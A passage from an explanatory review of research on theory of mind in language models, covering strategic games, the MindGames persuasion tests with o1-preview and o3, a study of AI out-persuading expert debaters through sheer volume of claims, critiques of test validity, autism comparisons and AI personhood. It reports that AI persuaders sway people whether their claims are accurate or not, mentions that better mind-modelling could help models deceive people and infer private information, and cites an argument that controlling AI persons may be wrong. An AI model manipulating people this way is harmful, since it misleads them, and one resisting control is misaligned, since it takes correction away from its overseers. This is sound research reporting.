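The employer's choice counts as 1 for not inspecting and 0 for inspecting, and the employee's as 1 for working and 0 for shirking. The weights η and κ set how strongly each kind of surprise changes the belief. If κ is zero, only fictitious play remains.

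Suppose an employee thinks there is a 0.5 chance of no inspection. She works, and the employer inspects. If η is 0.3, fictitious play lowers her belief to 0.5 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.35. She now expects another inspection, so she works again. An influence player also considers what the employer has just learned about her. With these numbers, the employer in the model had put the chance of her working at only 0.2, so her choice surprised him by 0.8. If κ is 0.3, this raises her belief by 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, to 0.59. She now expects no inspection, so she shirks. *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, a study of people with brain injuries, describes this alternation between the two choices as a marker of theory of mind.

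A reinforcement learner would also have worked again, because working had just been rewarded. Researchers therefore can't identify a player's strategy from one choice, but they may be able to from 150. They fit each strategy's weights to some of the player's choices, then compare how well the strategies predict the rest.

### Who earned more than a coin toss?

An employee who tosses a coin in every round will earn money in half of them, whatever the employer does. The table shows how the players compared. "Prediction first" means the researchers asked the model to predict the employer's choice before making its own. They did not try this with GPT-5, which already reasons before it answers.

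| Player | Rounds that paid | Rounds worked | Best-fitting strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54.5% | 34% | Influence play |
| GPT-5 | 53.3% | 34% | Influence play |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.1% | 5% | Reinforcement learning |
| GPT-4.1, prediction first | 55.6% | 47% | Influence play |
| DeepSeek | 35.9% | 1% | Reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek, prediction first | 50.2% | 40% | Fictitious play |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.4% | not reported | None beat a fixed rate of working |
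| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prediction first | 44.8% | 23% | Influence play |

GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, as did GPT-4.1 when prompted to predict first. All the others earned significantly less. Without that prompt, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked in almost every round, and the employer learned to inspect them. Matching people is a modest achievement, though, because they made money in only about seven more rounds out of 150 than they would have by tossing a coin.

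Asking for a prediction of the employer's choices raised the earnings of all three models the researchers tried it on. Only GPT-4.1 predicted those choices better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than guessing and Gemini did significantly worse, yet both earned far more than before. They probably gained mainly because changing predictions led them to vary their own choices, which made them harder to exploit. The predictions don't fit well with the more obvious explanation, that asking for them made the models think about the employer.

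For the same reason, the names of the strategies are a poor guide to understanding. Influence play, the most sophisticated strategy, fitted Gemini's choices even though Gemini was bad at predicting the employer. The best-fitting strategy is also only the best of those the researchers tried, so it may not reproduce a player's behaviour. Sohail and colleagues checked whether each fitted strategy could do this from scratch. Influence play passed for people. For DeepSeek without the extra prompt, reinforcement learning produced a simulated employee who worked in 66% of rounds, while DeepSeek itself worked in 1%. Even for GPT-5, influence play reproduced the earnings but underestimated how often the model switched between working and shirking.

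People, too, need a cue to think about their opponent. In *The Social Bayesian Brain* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014), people played repeated games against programs that reasoned about them. Participants who believed they were playing each other beat the sophisticated programs, while those who believed they were gambling in a casino lost to them.

### Staying one step ahead

The inspection game has only one kind of opponent. Sohail and colleagues' second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, has three, each reasoning more deeply than the last. They took the task from *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, which reports that most people can adapt to opponents of changing sophistication, though some do so much better than others.

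Suppose both players have mostly played rock so far. A level-0 opponent tends to repeat its own habits and plays rock again. A level-1 opponent expects the player to repeat *her* habits, and plays paper to beat her rock. A level-2 opponent expects her to play paper against its own habitual rock, so it plays scissors. To win, she has to reason exactly one step further than her opponent:

| Opponent | Opponent's move | Winning reply | Result if she always plays paper |
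|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Rock | Paper | Win |
| Level 1 | Paper | Scissors | Tie |
| Level 2 | Scissors | Rock | Loss |

The last column shows why a player who always reasons one step ahead does worse as opponents improve. DeepSeek's results fit this pattern, with its average score falling by 0.23 for each extra level, while people's fell by 0.03. GPT-5 was the only player whose score rose, by 0.06 per level, and it beat people and DeepSeek at all three levels.

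Sohail and colleagues fitted models to each player's moves to estimate what the player believed about the opponent's level. The estimates suggest that GPT-5 worked out which kind of opponent it faced. It adapted correctly to all three opponents, while people adapted well to level 0, partly to level 1, and not to level 2. If adapting was what won the game, individual people or runs of GPT-5 that adapted correctly more often should have scored significantly higher, but they did not.

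Asking DeepSeek for a prediction made its performance decline less steeply against better opponents, but did not change its overall score. The improvement from predicting first therefore doesn't occur in every game.

GPT-5 also had practical advantages over people. Its prompt listed the last ten rounds and it could reason for as long as it needed, while people had to remember the earlier rounds and choose within three seconds. The result shows that a language model can adapt its play to an opponent that is modelling it, whereas Llama-2 couldn't adapt even to one that never changed its move. But since the opponents were programs that followed fixed rules, GPT-5 could have found the pattern in their moves without attributing any expectations to them.

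### Telling someone just enough

Unlike a rock-paper-scissors player, who can only watch her opponent, a persuader can ask questions. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses this ability in MindGames, a game designed to test how well a persuader can plan to change someone's mind.

A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, such as plans for regulating AI. Each plan affects safety, the speed of development, and public trust. That makes nine facts, four of which the target doesn't know. The persuader may not lie, so he has to decide which facts to leave out. Suppose he wants plan A, and the target, who likes safety, speed, and trust, currently prefers plan C. The persuader can win by revealing that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. But if he also reveals that plan B increases both speed and trust, the target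 will choose B.

The target is a program that always chooses the best plan given its information and preferences. It answers questions about both truthfully but volunteers nothing, and flattery and rhetoric don't affect it. The persuader can see the target's information and preferences in the *revealed* version of the game but has to ask about them in the *hidden* version.

Guessing rarely works. Of the nine facts, two have to come out and two others must not. If a persuader reveals facts at random *n* times, sometimes repeating himself, his chance of winning is:

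P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance that both useful ones come up. His highest chance of winning is only 7.5%, when he reveals six facts.

The 124 human persuaders succeeded in 29% of hidden games and 22% of revealed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded in 78% of revealed games. In hidden games, it did significantly worse than people and no better than chance. It revealed 2.3 facts in its first message on average, compared with 0.5 for people, and had often revealed too much by the time it knew what the target wanted. It also seldom asked all the questions it needed to.

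Moore and colleagues conclude that people have a causal model of other minds and that language models appear to lack one. Their follow-up tests suggest a narrower problem. When they showed o1-preview an example of a successful game, its success rate in hidden games, where it could not see the answers from the start, rose to 60%. When they made it choose explicitly in each turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, it succeeded in 80% of games, as often as when it could see the answers. They ran only 20 games of each kind, but chance does not easily explain such a large improvement. Merely hinting that it might want to ask questions did not help. o1-preview seemed able to get the information and use it once the format made asking an obvious option.

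In MindGames, o1-preview used the information it had about the target very well, but didn't get the information it still needed. This differs from the explicit-to-applied gap, where a model correctly infers what Mary knows but doesn't use that inference, and so blames her for buying mouldy chips.

Oddly, people did no better when they could see everything the target knew and wanted, and many kept asking about it anyway. Some people never won and others won every time, and the researchers suspect that many struggled to take in the instructions. A persuader may have to track up to 17 pieces of information, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a poor understanding of minds.

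### When the target is a person

Real people can be swayed by rhetoric, and they often say what they want without being asked. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), Moore, Cooper and colleagues replaced the program with people in two more experiments and used a newer OpenAI model, o3. In one experiment, the targets played a role and earned a bonus for choosing the best plan for the values the researchers gave them. In the other, they followed their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the targets chose the persuader's plan.

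| Target | People, hidden | o3, hidden | People, revealed | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| Person playing a role | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| Person with their own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 repeated the earlier pattern, doing no better than chance when it had to ask what the target knew or wanted, but much better than people when it didn't have to ask. Against human targets, it did at least as well as human persuaders in hidden games and significantly better in revealed ones. It still asked few questions in hidden games, asking targets who were playing a role about what they knew or wanted only 0.4 times per game.

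To find out how o3 had won those games, the researchers worked out what the program would have chosen after hearing the facts o3 revealed in each one. In hidden games with role-playing targets, o3 persuaded 51% of the people, but the same facts would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. So o3 was not winning by choosing exactly the right facts for each target.

The targets hadn't been fooled either, since they almost never chose a plan that was worse, by the values they were given, than the one the program would have chosen. When two plans seemed equally good, the program kept its first choice, whereas a person could switch to the one the persuader wanted without losing anything. People also volunteered information, so persuaders had less need to ask for it. When targets followed their own values instead of assigned ones, persuaders could also try to change those values.

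Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 persuades through associations between what people say and what tends to work, while people can also reason about the causes of someone's behaviour. The claim about o3 is plausible. But the facts that human persuaders revealed to role-playing targets would also have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. When the targets were human, neither kind of persuader showed much sign of planning around what a particular target knew. The contrast between people and o3 depends on the hidden games against the program. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 may have failed there because of weak planning over several steps, or because it expected a more cooperative partner.

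### Out-persuading the experts

Even if o3 persuades people without much insight into them, a human expert with that insight might do better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked to an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The table compares the change in their ratings with the change after a chat about an unrelated subject.

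| Human persuaders | Number | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. It did not significantly improve their results.

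In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 also raised more money than canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers.

These effects faded within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. A few months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

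### Persuading with volume

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and limited it to messages of human length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also reduced its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness among the groups of human and AI persuaders. Accurate claims persuaded people no better than inaccurate ones, and people could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

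Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, open questions or their partner's values did no better than those who said they relied on facts. If understanding the other person were the key to persuading them, asking about their values should have helped. However, the persuaders reported their own strategies afterward, and some may have asked about their partner's values without knowing how to use the answers.

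Making many claims can also substitute for knowing the person. A doctor who knows that a patient smokes to calm his nerves can address that directly. A leaflet written by a stranger can list forty reasons to stop, and one of them will probably matter to him. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why more claims persuade more people, but their data can't separate it from other explanations, such as people taking a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

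MindGames is so hard for o3 when the program is the target because o3 can't safely say everything that might help. Every unnecessary fact risks making the wrong plan more attractive. In most attempts to persuade someone about a policy, an irrelevant argument does little harm, so a persuader can do well without knowing which argument will work. Knowing the person should matter more in conversations where the wrong remark does damage, such as a negotiation or a talk with someone who is grieving.

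Success at influencing people is therefore weak evidence that a persuader has a model of their minds, but it isn't evidence that the persuader lacks one. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade with information, so their experiments don't show how well it could tailor its arguments if it tried. Even with limits on its speed and message length, the AI matched some of the best debaters in the world.

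A better test is to vary what the persuader knows about a person and see whether that changes the result. The last MindGames experiment did this with people's real values. When o3 could see a target's survey answers, it succeeded in 94% of games, compared with 43% when it couldn't. This is the most direct sign in these studies that a language model can use knowledge of a real person's mind to influence them. However, it comes from only 41 games. Moore and colleagues excluded more than half of the games in that experiment, mostly because the target's first choice of plan didn't match their survey answers. When they relaxed this rule, the difference was no longer significant.

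## What the tests show about machine social understanding

GPT-5 almost always predicts correctly where a character with a mistaken belief will look, and it outperformed people at rock-paper-scissors against opponents that were modelling it. But it misjudged whether someone had acted reasonably in 60% of SimpleToM stories, usually by blaming them for not acting on facts they couldn't have known. Whether these results show social understanding depends partly on what the tests measure and what people mean by "understanding".

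### What a valid test has to rule out

Psychologists doubted their own tests before anyone gave those tests to language models. In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (2020), François Quesque and Yves Rossetti examined the classic ones and concluded that people can pass most of them without representing anyone else's mental state. They proposed two criteria for a valid test, which *FANToM* (2023), the paper that introduced the conversation test of that name, explains:

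- **Non-merging:** the test must require people to keep the other person's mental state separate from their own.
- **Mentalizing:** simpler processes must not be enough to produce the right answer.

Questions about true beliefs fail the first criterion because, as philosophers pointed out in 1978, someone can answer them correctly just by reporting their own belief. The story of Sam and the popcorn bag labelled "chocolate" meets the criterion for human readers, who know that the bag contains popcorn and so can't be reporting their own belief when they say that Sam expects chocolate. It is less clear whether the story meets the criterion for a language model. Lombardi and Lenci think many tests of language models fail it because a model processes the whole text and so has "omniscient knowledge". *FANToM* accepts that models have no point of view of their own, but argues that reading everything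 puts them in the position of an all-knowing observer. Such an observer still knows things that a character who has missed something does not.

The second view fits Sam's story better, because a model that merged her knowledge with its own information would wrongly answer "popcorn". But part of the worry remains. A child who has watched Anne move the marble has her own belief, which competes with Sally's. A model is given both "popcorn" and "chocolate" in the text, and may be keeping two statements apart without treating either as its own belief.

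The second criterion is harder to meet, since a model can get Sam's story right by always repeating what the label says. Other shortcuts come from general knowledge. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model might say that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually kept there. *FANToM* includes wrong answers that share many words with the conversation, to stop models from answering by matching words. Each precaution rules out one shortcut, but a critic can usually suggest another, which is the problem Povinelli raised.

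A single story can't easily meet both criteria. A model that always names the label fails Kosinski's version in which Sam looks inside the bag. But Sam's belief in that version matches the facts, so a right answer doesn't show that the model distinguished belief from fact. A test therefore needs false-belief stories for the first criterion and true-belief stories for the second. SimpleToM meets the first criterion better than the second because it has no stories in which the person knows the hidden fact.

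Cuzzolin concludes that current tests are unsuitable for studying machine theory of mind, citing a recent study which suggests that models may be able to solve them without explicitly simulating anyone's mental states. This conclusion is too strong, because according to theory-theory, people don't need to simulate other minds either. The tests fail the second criterion only if the models are doing something simpler than representing a mental state.

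### A common vocabulary

Researchers also use the same words for different abilities, so Quesque recruited 44 colleagues, including Baron-Cohen and Uta Frith, to agree on definitions. The work took six years, and *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (Quesque, Apperly and colleagues, 2024) reports the result. Of the 45 participants, 43 agreed to be listed as authors.

They recommend "mentalizing" as the general term for attributing mental states to oneself and others, and 90% agreed with that definition. They would drop "mindreading" and "cognitive empathy" because both mean the same thing as "mentalizing". "Theory of mind" would have a narrower meaning: using general knowledge about minds, such as that different people have different mental states, to think about what someone believes or feels. About 80% agreed with this narrower definition. A person who understood Sally purely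 by simulation would then be mentalizing without using a theory of mind.

Quesque told The Transmitter, in *The case for redefining 'theory of mind'*, that the old term encouraged people to think in absolutes: "With a theory, you have it or you don't have it." An ability comes in degrees, so researchers can describe autistic people as less efficient at mentalizing on average without saying they have no theory of mind. The new wording makes the weak claim about autism easier to state but provides no evidence for it.

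The distinction between mentalizing and having a theory of mind is useful for language models too. GPT-4o inferred beliefs fairly consistently in the stories about fruit and films, but its inferences often did not match its predictions. This is evidence that it could mentalize to some extent, but also evidence against a coherent theory of mind. Most research on language models still uses "theory of mind" for both, which makes the same results look contradictory.

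The vocabulary does not specify what counts as attributing a mental state. Even a very simple program can do it if printing the sentence "Sam thinks it's chocolate" is enough, but if attribution requires an internal representation of Sam's belief, researchers have to examine the model's internal workings to check for one.

### Matching people's answers or their reasoning

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a dilemma that Kosinski posed to critics. They must either accept the tests and the conclusion that language models have a theory of mind, or reject that conclusion and reconsider the tests, perhaps even stop using them on people.

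Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman reject this choice in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. They use the analogy of the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on a child's forehead. A child who sees the dot in a mirror and touches her own forehead seems to recognise herself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be a good one for children.

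*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains why the same test result can mean different things for people and language models. A test designed for people supports a conclusion about an ability only if certain assumptions about how people produce their answers are true. Independent evidence supports these assumptions in people, including how early theory of mind develops and how it can vary independently of general intelligence. A language model may produce the same answers in a different way, so its score needs its own supporting evidence.

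Hu, Sosa and Ullman think much of the disagreement about language models arises because researchers are asking different questions. Some ask whether a model infers the same mental state from an action as a person would. Others ask whether the model reaches its answer by the same computation people use. A still stronger claim is that this shared computation uses a theory of how mental states cause actions and works backwards from the action to the mental state, as Baker's Bayesian model does.

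Most positive results concern models' answers, while most negative ones come from altered stories meant to reveal differences in how those answers are computed, so both can be correct. Ullman's comparison with multiplication applies here too. If developers added an entry to a model's lookup table each time it failed, its scores would rise without it having learned to multiply. Hu, Sosa and Ullman prefer to study the computation, partly because nobody could test every behaviour that a theory of mind makes possible.

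They also warn that a model can fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. A child watching a puppet show can choose what to pay attention to, but a written story contains only what someone thought worth mentioning, so readers look for the point of each detail. In one altered story, a hard drive holds audio files, "yet, confusingly" its label says "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. A model may take "confusingly" as a hint that someone will be confused, and wrongly say that the engineer expects video. It would be responding to what the writer seemed to mean, which is often a good way to understand people.

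Their preferred standard, matching the human computation, is hard to apply because nobody knows exactly what computation people use. The debate between theory-theory and simulation is partly about this. The standard may also be stricter than understanding requires. A pocket calculator can multiply even though it doesn't do it the way a schoolchild does. The lookup table lacks a method that works for new numbers, but that method wouldn't have to be the one people use.

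A more informative test would check whether a model's method extends to unfamiliar cases. Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend some tests of this kind. In one, AGENT, a system might learn from scenes in which someone saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of going around a pit, and then have to interpret a scene in which someone goes through a hole in a barrier. GPT-4o did poorly by this standard because its answers about fruit did not predict its answers about films. The lookback mechanism in Llama-3 does better, since it works for whatever names and drinks a story contains, but the model became unreliable when researchers added a third character.

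### Four misconceptions about theory of mind

In *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025) describe four mistakes they think computer scientists, including themselves, make. They deliberately exaggerate each mistake and then qualify it.

A hospital robot would need different skills to work out what a patient wants, notice why he is moving towards something, and persuade him to take his medicine. Engineers have built robots with a theory-of-mind module, sometimes following Leslie's work, but it is a mistake to assume that people have such a module or that AI systems need one. Van der Meulen and colleagues cite a review of 40 brain-imaging studies in which theory-of-mind tasks involved many regions. The scans don't rule out a dedicated mechanism for reasoning about beliefs, since every task also needs memory and attention, but they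 are a reason to doubt that one score can measure the whole ability.

Not every social interaction requires theory of mind. Suppose a woman in a hot office asks a colleague to open the window. He gets up out of habit and wonders why she asked him only when he notices that she is sitting closer to it. Programs can also manage without theory of mind. Maia, a chess program trained on human games, correctly predicts a player's next move in about half of the positions that offer several sensible choices. In the negotiation game Coloured Trails, a program that had learned statistical patterns from people's games did about as well as one that reasoned explicitly about its partner.

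These examples make shortcuts harder to interpret. A machine may succeed at a social task without thinking about anyone's mind, but so may the man who gets up to open the window. Before counting a shortcut against a machine, researchers should check that people don't take it too.

Theory of mind also varies between people. Studies in Iran and China found that children there understood that people can have different knowledge before they understood that people can have different beliefs, the reverse of the order psychologists once thought universal. Statements such as "GPT-4 performs like a six-year-old" therefore compare a model with children from particular places, not with a universal stage of development. Van der Meulen and colleagues also cite the double empathy problem as evidence that people better understand those who resemble them, though the larger experiment by Crompton and colleagues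 counts against this.

The last misconception is that current AI systems already have a theory of mind. Van der Meulen and colleagues point out that most tests present a social situation from the outside, as a narrator would. Stories and online forums contain many such descriptions. Models including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 did much worse when researchers presented a situation from a participant's point of view than when they retold it in the third person. The researchers recommend testing AI systems in real interactions that include something unexpected.

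Such tests would be more realistic but not necessarily more valid. Hackenburg's persuasion experiments involved thousands of real conversations, yet the AI seems to have been more persuasive mainly because it made more claims. Realistic tests need controls for simpler explanations as much as the popcorn story and other written false-belief tasks do.

### Mindblind children and mindblind machines

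Researchers have interpreted failures by autistic children and by language models differently. After 16 autistic children pointed to the experimenter's pocket in 1985, Baron-Cohen and his colleagues concluded that the children lacked a mechanism for representing beliefs. When GPT-3.5 said that Sam expected chocolate in a transparent bag of popcorn, critics reinterpreted its earlier correct answers as the result of a shortcut.

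When autistic people or language models have passed tests of social understanding, sceptics have said that the test was too easy or that whoever passed had found some other way to the answer. Happé's suggestion that autistic people might be "hacking out" solutions is similar to the comparison between language models and Clever Hans. Such suggestions are easier to investigate in an open model, because researchers can intervene on its internal activity, which they can't do with an autistic adult.

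Arguments that are good in the debate about autism should also be considered in the debate about language models, and vice versa. Researchers who say that a model may have failed a test because it misunderstood transparency are making the same kind of point as those who say that an autistic child may have failed because the question was hard to follow. A single exception can also disprove a claim about all language models, just as it can disprove a claim about all autistic people, and GPT-3.5's mistakes are weak evidence about GPT-5.

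There are good reasons to interpret false-belief tests differently for children and language models. When a typically developing child passes one, psychologists can relate the result to a large body of research on how children's social abilities develop. Van der Meulen and colleagues point out that no comparable landmarks exist for language models. A four-year-old who can say where Sally will look has almost certainly been following other people's gaze for years, whereas a model that gives the same answer may be unable to keep track of who has heard what in a long conversation. Even in people, though, the link between test results and everyday social ability can be weak, as Gernsbacher and Yergeau argued about autism.

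Language models also learn very differently from children. In Baron-Cohen's theory, children come to understand beliefs in stages, starting with movement and gaze and then shared attention. A model trained only on text has never followed anyone's gaze. Training on pictures doesn't fully make up for this. A photograph can show a mother looking at a cup, but she can't notice that the viewer is looking at it too, as shared attention requires.

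If such a model can represent beliefs, it must have learned to do so without shared attention. Shared attention would then not be necessary for every system that understands beliefs, although it might still be necessary for children. If the model can't represent beliefs, "mindblindness" is still a misleading description, because Baron-Cohen used the word for a disruption of normal human development, which a language model never goes through.

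The AI researcher Murray Shanahan, quoted in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025), draws the same contrast between people, who learn language "through embodied interaction with other language users in a shared world", and language models, which do not. But many deaf children have difficulty with these tests, which suggests that children also learn about minds partly from language. Hu, Sosa and Ullman suggest training models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe" to see which kinds of language help. Raising a child without such words would be unethical, so language models might reveal something about human development even if they learn differently.

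### Comparing ChatGPT with autistic people

In *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?*, Attanasio, Mazza and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 with autistic and non-autistic people. They gave the chatbots two Italian tests in early 2024. One was a version of the Strange Stories, with 13 stories about things such as lies, jokes and double bluffs. The other asked what the main character would feel in each of 58 situations. The comparison groups were 51 autistic people, with an average IQ of about 100, and two groups of 54 non-autistic people, one for each test.

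| | Strange Stories (out of 13) | Emotions (out of 58) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic people (average) | 11.5 | 40.2 |
| Autistic people (average) | 9.5 | 35.2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 11 | 31 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13 | 38 |

Attanasio and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT's accuracy was halfway between that of the two groups of people, but only two of the four scores fit that description. ChatGPT-4 did better than both groups on the Strange Stories, and ChatGPT-3.5 did worse than both on emotions. Each chatbot took each test only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

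Attanasio and colleagues thought the chatbots' style resembled that of autistic people without intellectual disability. In one story, a woman tells a boy that she will have to drown her kittens if nobody takes them. Asked whether this was true, ChatGPT-3.5 answered that it couldn't tell without more details, then discussed animal ethics and the importance of neutering cats. Most non-autistic people answered briefly that she was trying to persuade him. The researchers saw a similar tendency to give irrelevant details in some autistic people's answers, but they acknowledge that they did not analyse style systematically.

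Even if a chatbot's answers closely resembled an autistic person's, that would be little evidence that the same computation produced them. Chatbots often give long answers even to questions that have nothing to do with other minds. An autistic person might add details for different reasons, such as wanting to be accurate or being unsure what the experimenter wants to know.

Autistic people's scores are also a poor yardstick for chatbots because they vary too much to provide a single "atypical" performance to match. On the Strange Stories, the autistic group averaged 9.5 out of 13, with a standard deviation of 2.9, compared with 1.3 for the non-autistic group. Many autistic participants therefore probably did as well as a typical non-autistic participant.

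The comparison can also harm autistic people. Attanasio and colleagues describe what ChatGPT does as "still a simulation". A reader who accepts this and also believes that ChatGPT resembles autistic people may suspect that autistic people only simulate understanding too. Nothing in the study supports that suspicion, which is a new form of the "hacking" explanation. The researchers hope that ChatGPT could help autistic people interpret everyday social situations. To find out whether it can, they would need to measure how good its advice is rather than how closely it resembles autistic people.

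### Theory of mind, personhood and consciousness

Ward proposes that an AI system can be a person only if it has agency, theory of mind and self-awareness. These may not be enough, since having a body and a lasting identity may matter too. To meet the theory-of-mind condition, a system must have mental states about mental states, such as beliefs about what others believe, and be able to use them to communicate and interact. A model that correctly infers that Mary is unaware of the mouldy chips but blames her for buying them would do better at attributing mental states than at using those attributions.

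Ward's reasoning for this condition draws on philosophers including Kant and Dennett. Part of being a person is treating others as persons, which requires understanding that they have their own beliefs and aims. Ward also uses Paul Grice's account of communication. On this account, when a guest tells her host "It's cold in here", she intends him to recognise that she intends him to close the window, so even a simple hint depends on several layers of thought about thought.

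To judge agency, Ward follows Dennett in asking whether it is useful to describe a system as having beliefs and goals. A system could meet that standard through its behaviour alone. Philosophers who think a belief must be an internal representation would want evidence like that from probes and interventions. Ward considers the evidence about current systems inconclusive, but thinks that if some AI systems are persons, it may be wrong to keep trying to control them.

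Other consequences don't depend on whether an AI system is a person. According to a survey in the volume edited by Alon and colleagues, models with a better theory of mind could infer private information, deceive people more effectively and encourage unjustified trust. Ward adds that the same ability could help AI systems understand what people want and cooperate with them. These consequences depend on how the systems behave, so someone who loses her savings to a manipulative chatbot is harmed just as much if it had no real beliefs about her.

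It would be dangerous to treat theory of mind as a condition of personhood for everyone. Newborn babies probably wouldn't meet it, and if the strong claim about autism had been true, autistic people wouldn't have met it either. Ward proposes the conditions for AI systems and doesn't conclude that people who fail to meet them aren't persons, but these cases show why a psychological test shouldn't decide who deserves moral concern. Ward notes that the law already protects animals from suffering even where it doesn't regard them as persons.

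Ward calls consciousness important for how people should treat AI systems but does not include it among the three conditions. The paper gives no explicit argument for leaving it out, but there is a good reason to do so. Theory of mind concerns other minds, whereas consciousness is having experiences of one's own. An animal might feel pain without any idea that other animals have minds, and a language model might correctly predict that Sam will be disappointed by the popcorn without feeling anything itself.
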